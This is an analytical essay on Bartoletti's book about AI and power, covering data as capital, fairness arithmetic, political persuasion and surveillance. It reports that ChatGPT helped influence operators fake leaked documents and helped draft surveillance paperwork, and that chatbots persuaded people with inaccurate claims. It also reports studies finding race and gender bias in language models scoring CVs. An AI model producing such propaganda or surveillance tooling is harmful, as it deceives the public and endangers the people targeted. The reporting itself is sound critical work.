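# Ivana Bartoletti's "An Artificial Revolution: On Power, Politics and AI" (2020)

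## The book, its main argument and its reception

*An Artificial Revolution: On Power, Politics and AI* is a political essay on artificial intelligence by Ivana Bartoletti, an Italian-born privacy specialist who has also been active in British Labour politics. The Indigo Press published the 144-page pocket book in 2020 as the third in its Mood Indigo series. Bartoletti wrote it for general readers. In *Ivana Bartoletti*, an interview from the weeks before publication, she told Dawn Walter (2020) that she wanted something "digestible" that people could discuss at the kitchen table. She argues that AI is a matter of power, and that citizens and lawmakers therefore have to decide what it is for because better engineering will not settle that question.

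The publisher gives 20 May 2020 as the publication date. Some booksellers list the paperback for 2 July in Britain and 1 October elsewhere. Walter mentions an e-book for 20 May, so the electronic edition probably came first. Bartoletti finished writing more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and put generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or code on request) into mass use. The systems that worried her in 2020 mostly scored people, sorted them or chose what to show them.

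In the preface Bartoletti speaks as a feminist, a "privacy leader" and a politician, and all three roles come from her career. She has a background in human rights and law, advised a minister of human rights, and managed information governance for the counter-fraud service of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The Ilford Recorder covered her campaign as Labour's candidate for the London Assembly seat of Havering and Redbridge. She also chaired the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to the Labour Party. In 2018, according to Deloitte's profile *Ivana Bartoletti*, she co-founded Women Leading in AI, a network that lobbies for women to have a say in the rules for AI. By November 2020 she was a technical director at the consultancy Deloitte. AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026) lists her as global chief privacy and AI governance officer at Wipro, a multinational technology services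 company.

Bartoletti criticises corporate AI but has spent much of her working life advising corporations about it. She presents this experience as a qualification, citing in the preface her years of work with governments, companies, coders and policymakers. She told AI Magazine that she came to the field through an interest in who holds power and whose interests it serves.

Bartoletti opens with "What Is AI?" and "Challenging the Sanctity of Data", then turns to "Algorithms and the Rise of Populism", "AI as Control" and "Reshaping Labour". The last three of the eight chapters are "Why Don't We Have an Anti-AI Movement?", "Oppression and Resistance" and "The Ethics Industry". The title of the conclusion, "Political Artefacts Need Political Answers", is a compact statement of her thesis.

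### The central argument

Put as a chain of steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

- Technology embodies choices that people made.
- Those choices give power to some people and take it from others.
- In a democracy, choices that distribute power belong to politics.
- So no technical repair can settle them.

The way machine learning works makes the opening step easy to grant. Machine learning is the technique behind most of what people now call AI. Engineers do not write out rules for the program to follow. They give it a large set of examples and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs score well on that measure. Take a bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Somebody has to decide which past borrowers count as evidence, which facts about them to record, and whether a payment three months late is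 a default. The arithmetic comes afterwards. This is the sense in which Bartoletti attacks the "myth of 'data neutrality'" and describes the collection of data as an act of choice. (She also describes it as an act of violence, a much stronger claim that needs its own defence.)

The claim that these choices distribute power is empirical, and it holds far better for some systems than for others. The bank's definition of default decides who gets credit, while the settings of a program that controls a greenhouse's temperature decide very little about anyone's standing. Bartoletti is concerned with systems like the bank's, and she tests them by asking what AI is for and who it is there to serve, two questions that Walter quotes from early in the book. The same concern explains her impatience with the idea that the remedy is more women in coding. She agrees that technology needs more women, but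 she thinks it matters more to have them at the top of companies and countries, where people decide what the technology is for.

The book's example of a political choice presented as a technical one comes from the NHS. The British government encouraged patients to put health questions to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to take some strain off family doctors. Treated as a technical proposal, this raises the question of whether Alexa's answers are accurate. Bartoletti objects that the health service was short of money, that funding it is a political decision, and that the voice assistant drew attention away from that decision. She accepted in the interview that technology can bring "enormous advantages" to health care, though it can't replace funding.

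One could accept all this and still doubt that such choices belong to democratic politics. Societies leave many decisions that involve power to private parties, such as whom to hire and what to charge, and intervene only in limited ways. Perhaps individuals could protect themselves here too, by refusing to hand over their data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, partly supports this approach. It requires organisations that handle personal data to have a legal ground for doing so, such as consent. It also gives people rights to see, correct and sometimes erase the data held about them, and restricts significant decisions made by machines alone.

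Bartoletti supports the GDPR, but she does not believe that individual control is enough. People are online most of the time, in homes and cities full of sensors, and they click through pages of privacy notices. She proposes treating privacy as a collective good. On this view, personal information is a public asset that deserves strong protection, through the design of systems and through regulators who enforce the law, whatever any one user agreed to. This fills the gap in the argument reasonably well. If the harm falls on people together, and no one can escape it by choosing carefully, somebody has to decide for the group, and in a democracy that means politics. It works less well for a decision like the bank's, where the injured party is an identifiable person with a complaint that a court or an ombudsman might be able to handle.

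Bartoletti is most direct in rejecting technical fixes. She writes in the preface that technology is behind much of the polarisation of public life, but that "technology itself won't fix this. Only politics will." She dislikes the word "bias" for the same reason. She knows that it is a technical term, but told Walter that it "feels wrong" because it suggests that a technical solution might exist. She follows the legal scholar Sandra Wachter in holding that nobody can automate fairness, and that people who want fair outcomes from an algorithm must first make a deliberate social choice about what those outcomes are.

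Read literally, "only politics" is too strong, and Bartoletti herself accepts some technical fixes. In the same interview she says that engineers can build privacy into a system's design, and that new technologies for doing so need more research and investment. Her view is defensible if it means that people have to decide what they want from a system before anyone can say whether a fix works. When engineers go first, they end up making that decision by default. This reading still leaves engineers plenty to do, and it fits her insistence that she has not written an anti-technology book.

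### Two ways for a machine to be political

The argument relies heavily on the word "political", which can mean quite different things. The standard treatment is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), an essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner in the journal *Daedalus*. Bartoletti's closing title, which includes the phrase "political artefacts", echoes his, but the phrase has been common in the study of technology for decades, so the echo alone doesn't prove that she took it from him.

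Winner distinguishes two kinds of case. In one, the design of a device settles a dispute in a community, and a different design would have settled it differently. His best-known example is a set of bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Winner says the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept out the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on buses, though later scholars have disputed this story. Bridges in general don't have this effect. Because the technology is flexible, Winner says, one has to look at who was able to choose the design.

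Winner's other kind of case is a technology that goes with a certain political order whatever its design. In the strong form, the technology requires that order as a practical necessity. His clearest example is the atom bomb, because any state that has one, democratic or not, must keep it under a rigid, centralised chain of command. In the weak form, the technology is only "strongly compatible" with the order. Advocates of solar power said at the time that it suited a democratic society because communities can own and understand small local installations, but none of them thought solar panels required democracy.

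Most of Bartoletti's argument requires only that AI be political in the way Winner's bridge is, through the choices of the people who commission it. A welfare office could use much the same records and software to hunt for fraud or to find people who have never claimed the money they are due. Whoever commissions the system decides which, and a legislature can overrule them. Some of what she says goes further. When she told Walter that data "is capital thus behaving as such", and listed accumulation and hierarchy among its characteristics, she was describing a tendency that would persist whoever wrote the software. That looks like the weak form of Winner's argument, since AI that depends on huge stores of data suits those who can amass them. *Artificial Intentions* (2026), a paper on AI in government, draws on Winner to make a similar claim that AI, as well as serving as a tool, creates demand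 for particular kinds of data, expertise and infrastructure, so partnerships between governments and companies can deepen private power.

The remedy depends on which sense is right. If AI is political in the way the bridges were, laws about design and use can fix what is wrong with it. If it tends towards concentration, lawmakers also have to counteract that tendency, for instance by limiting how much data one firm may gather. If AI were like the bomb, no regulation could make it democratic, and the only real decision would be whether to have it. Bartoletti's comparison between AI and nuclear weapons suggests this last reading, but her proposals don't support it, and I think they are the better guide to what she believes.

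Winner also offers a reason for Bartoletti's urgency. He noticed that once people depend on a large technical system, the need to keep it running tends to override every other consideration. Anyone who objects in the name of liberty or equality is told that this is "no way to run a railroad". His example was a plan to fuel nuclear reactors with recycled plutonium. Because thieves or terrorists might steal the plutonium, a country that relied on it would have a seemingly compelling case for vetting workers, tapping telephones and searching without the usual limits. A society can choose not to adopt such a system, but once it has, people who still object look like dreamers. If AI systems resemble this even slightly, the time to argue about their purpose is before hospitals, employers and ministries rely on them. Bartoletti complained in 2020 that hardly anyone was doing so.

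### Reception

The book came out with endorsements from public figures, which its publisher had gathered as publicity and which are not independent criticism. They came from the Labour MPs David Lammy and Yvette Cooper, among others, as well as Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrats' spokesperson on the digital economy in the House of Lords, and Frances O'Grady, then general secretary of the Trades Union Congress. Most of the endorsers belonged to the British centre-left, where Bartoletti was herself active, which shows the circles the book was addressed to. The one AI researcher among them was Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield, whose comment is quoted most fully in an American bookseller's listing for *An Artificial Revolution*. Sharkey called it "an angry book" and thought that with data violence Bartoletti had reached "the nub of the problem".

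The book received only a few brief notices, and the Portobello Bookshop's page for it reproduces the main ones. Fiona Sharp of Independent Book Reviews found it "a great read" with enough information to make someone look further, and the bookshop Burley Fisher Books included it in its books of 2020 with a one-line recommendation. An article from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, quoted Bartoletti on why data is not neutral. She also discussed the book on several podcasts, including Global Partners Digital's *In beta, episode 10 (S2)* (2020). Searches in English and Italian found no review in a scholarly journal or newspaper, so as far as one can tell, no specialist has examined the book's evidence in print.

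Ordinary readers have said more about the book, though there aren't many of them. In February 2026 its page on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, showed 96 ratings. Sixty-five of these, about two thirds, were four or five stars, and the average was 3.75. The score is a weak guide to the book's quality because these readers chose both to read the book and to rate it. The written comments are more useful.

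Three readers found the book repetitive, even though it has only 144 small pages. One of them, writing in May 2024, also thought that it took some points for granted and left other claims without support. In August 2020, an otherwise delighted reader said that the discussion lacked depth but made up for it with breadth. One reader was not always convinced by the arguments about "data violence", and another thought that populism has deeper causes than AI. Admirers tend to praise the questions Bartoletti asks, above all what AI is for.

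Three readers complained that the book had dated. All of them wrote in 2024 or 2025, after ChatGPT had changed what most people mean by AI, and one added that this was hardly Bartoletti's fault. But a reader in January 2023 recommended the book more highly because public alarm about AI was growing, and another in April 2025 compared Bartoletti to Cassandra, the prophet whose true warnings nobody believed.

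## Data as capital and data as violence

Bartoletti holds that data is capital: companies and states accumulate it, a few of them end up with most of it, and it gives them power over everyone else. She thinks people misunderstand data because they picture it as oil, a comparison she told Walter she was "so tired of hearing". Oil lies in the ground until somebody, no matter who, drills for it. A country that strikes oil has to decide how to share the proceeds, but if data is capital, sharing the proceeds fairly would still leave some people holding the records and others being judged by them.

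### Capital, not oil

In the interview, Bartoletti mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. Jathan Sadowski, then at the University of Sydney, had worked out an academic version a year earlier. *When data is capital* (2019) supplies a mechanism, starting from Karl Marx. A worker who sells labour to buy coffee turns a commodity into money and the money into another commodity, then stops, because the aim was to get coffee. A capitalist starts with money, buys goods, sells them for more money and has no reason to stop.

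Sadowski argues that firms now treat data as capitalists treat money. They gather it without a particular use in mind, assuming it will be worth something one day. He quotes Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had held senior posts at Google and Baidu, saying in 2017 that big companies sometimes launch products "not for the revenue, but for the data". For example, the American manufacturer Whirlpool asked its government for tariffs against LG and Samsung, which were selling internet-connected appliances such as refrigerators cheaply. According to Sadowski, the Korean firms kept prices low because they were counting on the data that households would produce by using the appliances.

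Sadowski also explains that the oil comparison is wrong to treat data as a raw material, because somebody has to manufacture data by deciding what to record. Other critics treat data as a commodity that users produce without pay and platforms sell to advertisers. Sadowski prefers a model from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described useful connections and a good education as forms of capital because their owners can, in the right conditions, turn them into money. Data works similarly, and it can also be useful without being turned into money, as when police use it to watch a neighbourhood.

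Bartoletti's version is shorter and claims more. She lists accumulation, hierarchies, extraction, colonialism, nationalism "and even patriarchy" as characteristics data has because it is capital. Sadowski's mechanism accounts for accumulation and for extraction, which he defines as taking data without meaningful consent or fair payment. Patriarchy is harder to derive from that mechanism. Bartoletti told Patete (2026), in *Artificial intelligence? "It's a matter of power, not just of technology"*, that some medical models underestimate women's pain and heart risk because the clinical records behind them are skewed. But a public hospital could produce the same skew without ever selling or hoarding records.

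Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, offer a possible link. They argue that capitalism depends on hierarchies of race and gender, for example through wage gaps and property laws, so one would expect anything that behaves like capital to reproduce them. This is a theory of capitalism as a whole, and a reader can doubt it while still accepting that data tends to accumulate in a few places.

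The comparison with colonialism has a similar weakness. Walter reports that the book describes data extractivism, the taking of data from people and places that get little in return, as a new form of colonialism. Sadowski gives the example of Facebook and Google subsidising internet services in India and Africa, which connected poor people and also tied them to the companies' platforms. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias go further in the *Preface for The Costs of Connection*, writing that colonial powers annexed land, resources and the bodies that worked on them, and that companies now annex human life itself through data.

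*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) also draws on *The Costs of Connection* for the obvious objection that colonial rule involved brutal physical violence and data collection doesn't. The analogy describes the terms of the exchange well enough, and it fits the low-paid data-labelling work that companies send to poorer countries. But it describes poorly how companies get people to accept those terms, because a person who takes a subsidised connection usually wants it.

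### Why consent is not enough

Sadowski objects to relying on consent, the usual answer to data extraction, because most digital contracts are take-it-or-leave-it and hardly anyone could read them all. He cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters in a year would take 76 eight-hour days. Bartoletti made much the same point to Känzig (2022) in *On Digital Ethics*, saying that passengers don't have to be aircraft mechanics to trust a plane and that browsing a website should be as easy.

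Shorter policies would help with that, but they wouldn't solve the deeper problem that one person's data is usually about other people as well. "There is no such thing as personal data that belongs to you only", Bartoletti told Känzig, giving the example of a Covid infection, which matters to everyone nearby. Similarly, anyone who uploads an address book hands over the phone numbers of friends who never agreed to it. Individuals also have very little bargaining power. As Sadowski points out, one person's record may be worth almost nothing while the records of millions are immensely valuable, so no company needs any particular person's agreement.

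This is a good argument for common rules, and it explains why Bartoletti calls privacy a collective good. But a health ministry could quote her remark to Känzig that "our data should belong to all of us" to justify demanding everyone's medical records. She doesn't want that. In 2020 she called the choice between privacy and health a trap and, following the historian Yuval Noah Harari, warned that Covid data could later be used for surveillance.

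Bartoletti's position is consistent if the public collectively decides how anyone may use data but doesn't gain collective access to it. Even then, a majority can decide badly. Klein and D'Ignazio note that personal data has become a legal weapon in the United States against people seeking abortions. Those people need an individual right to refuse the use of their data, whatever the community has agreed, so collective privacy has to supplement individual rights rather than replace them.

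### Does data explain corporate power?

The strongest evidence for the charge of extraction comes from generative AI. Developers trained their models largely on text and images from the public web, mostly without asking or paying the people who created this material. Authors and publishers went to court. In July 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco approved a settlement in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, will pay $1.5 billion for using pirated books. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the payment is about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, about 91% of which had been claimed by authors or publishers. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in an American copyright case, and the case as one of dozens of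 such disputes. The judge rejected arguments that the settlement was too small.

Bartoletti could cite the payment as proof that the taking was real, but the law behind it is less helpful to her. William Alsup, an earlier judge in the case, found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal. Anthropic did wrong by getting millions of books from pirate websites. People whose forum posts or holiday photographs went into a training set have no share in this settlement, and they would find little support in Alsup's reasoning for seeking their own.

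Extracting data does not by itself produce concentration, either. Unlike oil or money, data can be copied while the original stays where it was, so holding it gives a company an advantage only if rivals can't get it too. Only Facebook had its record of who knew whom, and the argument that extraction leads to concentration suits the platforms Bartoletti was writing about in 2020. But any company with the right software can collect public web pages, so access to those pages cannot explain why so few companies lead in generative AI.

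Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is a better candidate. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. At Anthropic's current rate, the book settlement would pay for about two weeks of compute.

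Spending on that scale keeps most competitors out, but other factors matter too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, less than outsiders had generally estimated, though the very strongest may have used more. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his point about algorithms, because a company also needs compute to try out new ones and to serve its customers.

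If know-how counts for so much, it matters who has it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. That would favour companies that already have the best models and the hardware to use them for research.

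But methods leak, and cheaper training helps those who are behind. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that Anthropic's figures are bad news for slowing the spread of AI, because a developer might need less hardware than regulators plan to monitor. Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, already spread AI. The best of them are Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed models. A hospital or a university can run such a model without owning its training data, although it still has to pay for hardware.

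Bartoletti was right to expect concentration, but data accounts for less of it than she thought. Much of the power of today's AI companies comes from traditional capital, such as money, chips and buildings. Data still matters when only one company has it, as with users' conversations with that company's chatbot. Sadowski suggests something like capital controls on data, which would limit what a company may collect and how much it may hold. Such limits would protect people from profiling but would do much less to loosen a company's hold on compute. Copyright payments might strengthen the leading companies, since few start-ups could afford $1.5 billion.

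### What the word "bias" leaves out

While data as capital is about who gains from data, Bartoletti uses "data violence" to mean the harm done to people through choices about what to collect on them, how to classify them and how to act on the result. Anna Lauren Hoffmann had already used the term in *Data Violence and How Bad Engineering Choices Can Damage Society* (2018). In the interview, Bartoletti credits Caroline Criado-Perez with helping people see that data isn't neutral. Criado-Perez's book *Invisible Women* showed how often designers and researchers leave women out of their data.

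Bartoletti objects to the word "bias". According to Walter, the book considers it a "soft term", which people leave unchallenged until they accept bias itself as inevitable. One Goodreads reader concluded that people should instead say racism, sexism and discrimination. Her other objection rests on Wachter's claim that nobody can automate fairness, which one can check with arithmetic.

Suppose a tax office uses a program to choose which returns to investigate (this example is not from the book). In each of two groups, the program flags 80% of the returns that have serious errors, and 80% of the returns it flags have serious errors.

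| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest taxpayers wrongly flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

An honest taxpayer in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B, though the program is equally good at finding errors in both groups and its warnings are equally reliable. Nobody has made a programming mistake. If *p* is the share of true cases in a group, *r* the share of them that the program finds and *v* the share of its flags that are correct, then the share of honest people it wrongly flags has to be

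*p*/(1 − *p*) × *r* × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

With *r* and *v* both at 0.8, this comes to 0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 20% when half the group are true cases and 5% when a fifth are. If the groups differ in *p* and the program makes mistakes, having the same *r* and *v* for each group guarantees that honest people in different groups are treated unequally.

The office could close the gap by bringing group A's rate down to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, but it would then flag only 125 people in that group and miss 400 of the 500 true cases. Or it could bring group B's rate up to 20% by investigating another 120 honest people, which would help nobody. Calculation can't settle whether it matters more to catch errors or to spare the innocent, or whether the groups should bear the mistakes equally, so somebody has to decide. This is the "socially conscious choice" that Bartoletti asks for.

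Calculation is still very useful. The office needs to count to learn about the 20% and the 5%. A more accurate program would shrink both numbers, and nobody needs a theory of justice to want that. Wachter evidently agrees that measurement is useful. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, written with Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, she argues that European courts judge discrimination in context, and then proposes a standard statistic to help them do it. The figures in the table could also be wrong from the start. If inspectors have always looked harder at group A, they will have found more errors there, and the program will have learned from those skewed records. Bartoletti's emphasis on who collects the data, and why, helps to identify this problem.

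Measuring bias can also correct expectations about who loses. Bartoletti gave Patete the example of recruitment software that marks down women's CVs because it learned from years of hiring men. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), by Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues, tested whether language models do something similar. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates' apparent gender and race so that differences in qualifications could not explain differences in score.

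The models scored women higher than comparable men, and Black men lower than comparable white men. The researchers estimated that this could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the pattern is a reason not to infer a system's prejudices from the history of the society that produced it. Simply calling these models sexist and racist would wrongly suggest that they favoured men, and would miss that the racial penalty fell on Black men in particular.

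### Is it violence?

A small gap in the scores of CVs is unjust, and across millions of applications it would deprive many people of a job, but calling it violence still sounds odd. The word seems much more natural for what happened in early 2026, when Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexual images of women and minors without their consent. Patete's interview with Bartoletti mentions investigations in Britain, France and at EU level. In it, Bartoletti said that the case had made visible something already widespread, and that such images mainly affect women and girls.

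Each of these images involves an identifiable victim, a person who asked for it, and a company whose product made it. The remedies Bartoletti lists include specific criminal offences, rapid removal and bans on "nudify" models, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones. For skewed decisions about jobs and credit, she recommends impact assessments and independent audits. These are sensible responses to different problems, and calling both problems "data violence" makes it harder to see why the responses differ. The term also doesn't fit the Grok case very neatly, because Bartoletti uses it for choices about recording and classifying people, while the harm here comes from a machine that makes pictures.

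Bartoletti puts the claim most boldly in the preface, writing that collecting data is "in itself" an act of violence. This can't be right as it stands, because cancer registries and surveys of domestic abuse also collect data. She also draws on Criado-Perez, who complains that too few people collect data about women, a problem that often has to be solved by collecting more. Sadowski notices the same difficulty, pointing out that authorities track poor people of colour more closely than others, yet facial recognition has failed on darker faces because too few of them were in the training data.

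The weaker claim that deciding whom to count and whom to leave out can do serious harm still holds. The Goodreads reader who was not always convinced by data violence suspected that the problem might be partly semantic, and it largely is. "Violence" has one advantage over "bias" because it makes people ask who harmed whom. But "discrimination" prompts the same question about the CVs and the tax returns, and lawyers already know how to apply it.

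## Persuasion, surveillance and work

Bartoletti argues that data gives some people power over others, then looks at how they use that power on voters, on people under surveillance and on workers. Most of what she describes was already happening in 2020, and there are now six more years of evidence about it.

### How targeted persuasion works

Bartoletti's "architecture of persuasion" consists of the profiling, targeting and ranking systems through which platforms steer what people buy, see and believe. Political campaigns use it mainly by buying behavioural advertising, which works roughly like this:

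1. A platform records what each person watches, searches for and lingers over, often on other websites as well as its own.
2. Software uses these records to estimate how likely each person is to click, share or give money. A party can also upload a list of its donors and ask the platform to find people who resemble them.
3. The party supplies several versions of a message. The platform tries them on small groups, counts the responses and shows the successful versions more widely.
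4. Each time someone opens the app, an automatic auction picks an advertisement, based on the price offered and how likely that person is to respond. The response then goes into the person's record.

A platform can find out which messages work by counting responses, without anyone having to understand why they work. Voters usually can't tell why they were shown an advertisement, or what the same party is telling their neighbours.

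Bartoletti considers this a breach of "our integrity, our true selves" and wants to redefine privacy as freedom from persuasion, even from nudges. Taken literally, that would rule out election leaflets, and parties exist to persuade people. Her complaint is much stronger against persuaders who hide whom they target and why.

She also says that the architecture "benefits populists around the world", because algorithmic advertising is obscure and complex and lets them reach exactly the right people. Obscurity does help, since rivals and journalists can't answer an advertisement they haven't seen. But every party can buy the same advertisements, so this doesn't explain why populists would benefit more than others. The most likely reason is that the system favours whatever gets a reaction. If a furious message about immigrants draws more clicks than a careful one about pensions, the auction makes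 the furious one cheaper to spread.

The Goodreads reader who thought populism has deeper causes than AI traced it to changing values and a feeling among poorer and middle-class people of being left behind, which AI then made worse. American data on polarisation, a related trend, gives this objection some support. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reported in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet and social media least.

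Bartoletti had partly answered the objection in the book. She writes that she doesn't intend to blame social media for the rise of populism, and also lists stagnating incomes and growing inequality as causes. She claims social media has been "perhaps the most effective tool of populists". She and her critic agree that technology amplifies something that has other causes. They differ over how much, which depends partly on whether a message aimed at a particular person persuades better than one written for everybody.

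### What the chatbot experiments found

When Bartoletti was writing, the most famous claims about targeting voters came from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users and said it could fit messages to voters' personalities. In *Digital Propaganda and Emotional Micro-Targeting*, Boler and Davis (2020) interviewed the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who had investigated the firm, and Tamsin Shaw, who had written about combining psychology with big data in this way. A chatbot should be ideal for such targeting because it can write a different argument for every voter.

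Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 British adults. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. On average, the conversations moved people about nine points further than they would otherwise have moved. The researchers then measured what made a model more persuasive:

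| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times the compute | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size | 3.50 |

Tailoring hardly mattered, and none of the three methods added as much as one point. The number of checkable claims a model made mattered much more. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than models told only to be persuasive.

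A year later, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, they found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and made it write replies of human length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

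These results support a different mechanism from Bartoletti's. The AI was more persuasive because it produced more claims than a person could, and it needed very little information about the listener. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people largely couldn't tell them apart. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Inventing figures therefore gives a populist no advantage over an honest opponent who has as many real ones, except that real figures take longer to find.

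The experiments don't show that targeting is useless. The researchers tailored arguments using people's stated opinions and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party, whereas a platform has years of data on its users' behaviour. More importantly, targeting also means choosing whom to approach, which the experiments didn't test because the researchers paid everyone to take part. A campaign that finds the few thousand undecided voters in a marginal seat gains a great deal even if it sends them all the same message. Language models may make such voters easier to find, since they can infer people's politics from what they write online, according to *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026).

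Persuading someone in a conversation is also far from winning an election. Five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to discuss policy with a machine without being paid. Changing people's opinions also may not change their behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

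This evidence supports Bartoletti's larger point about power better than her point about profiles. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if the best persuader is an AI model, the company that built it can decide which positions it will argue for, even when every campaign has equal access. However, the 2025 experiments showed that a small model anyone can download could, after some extra training in persuasion, match a version of GPT-4o, which would help small local campaigns as well as troll farms.

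### Influence campaigns

In the four years that governments running covert propaganda have had ChatGPT, they have so far used it mostly for office work. In *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (8 October 2026), OpenAI described two campaigns whose accounts it had banned. The Russian one ran a sham research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

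They also used it to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of these false stories spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone viewed, liked or answered.

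OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. The company has an interest in saying so, and it sees only what people do with its own product. Still, although AI could write both the articles and the comments, only the articles had an audience, because editors published them to their existing readers.

The campaigns' reach has grown since the first such reports. In 2024, according to The Record, none of the campaigns OpenAI had found scored above 2 out of 6 on a scale of how far an operation spreads. OpenAI gave the Russian campaign of 2026 a 5, making it the first campaign it had disrupted at that level. But another Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, seems to have reached relatively small audiences although it was elaborately constructed.

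A commercial case from the United States fits Bartoletti's account more closely. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators", businesses that hire actors to perform scripts written with AI. Their nearly identical, sensational videos attacking Democrats reached millions of viewers. The businesses needed only a platform where outrage makes money, not a foreign government or a psychological profile of each viewer.

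### Surveillance and the prediction of violence

Readers of the book often single out its account of surveillance in China. The best-documented system of that period is a police platform in Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for such things as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Each of these facts is innocent by itself, but combining them lets police treat any departure from routine as grounds for a visit.

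Officials still want systems like this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. ChatGPT helped draft paperwork but did not run the surveillance, and OpenAI's report doesn't establish that anyone built the system.

Bartoletti's American example is HARPA, a proposed health research agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm. The Suzanne Wright Foundation suggested it in 2017 to work on pancreatic cancer and other difficult diseases. Chief Healthcare Executive reported that after the mass shootings in El Paso and Dayton in August 2019, the foundation lobbied the White House to add a project called Safe Home. According to Countable, a civic information site, Safe Home would have used AI to look for "neurobehavioral signs"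 that someone was about to become violent. The data might have come from devices such as smartwatches.

Axios' *White House considers new mental illness project to target violent behavior* (2019) raised the objection that most mentally ill people aren't violent and most mass shooters have no diagnosed mental illness. Another objection is that mass shooters are very rare. Suppose that 100 of a country's 250 million adults will commit a mass shooting next year, and that the software recognises 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Real software is unlikely to be that accurate, but even this software would flag about 2.5 million harmless people along with 99 future killers. The police could not investigate them all, and they would learn almost nothing about any one person from the list.

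The HARPA proposal eventually led to a real agency. According to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health*, two former Obama staff members wrote a white paper for such an agency, Joe Biden's campaign took up the idea, and the government established ARPA-H in 2022. The programmes in ARPA-H's *Our Story* include work on genetic medicines and healthy ageing. Safe Home seems never to have got beyond a proposal.

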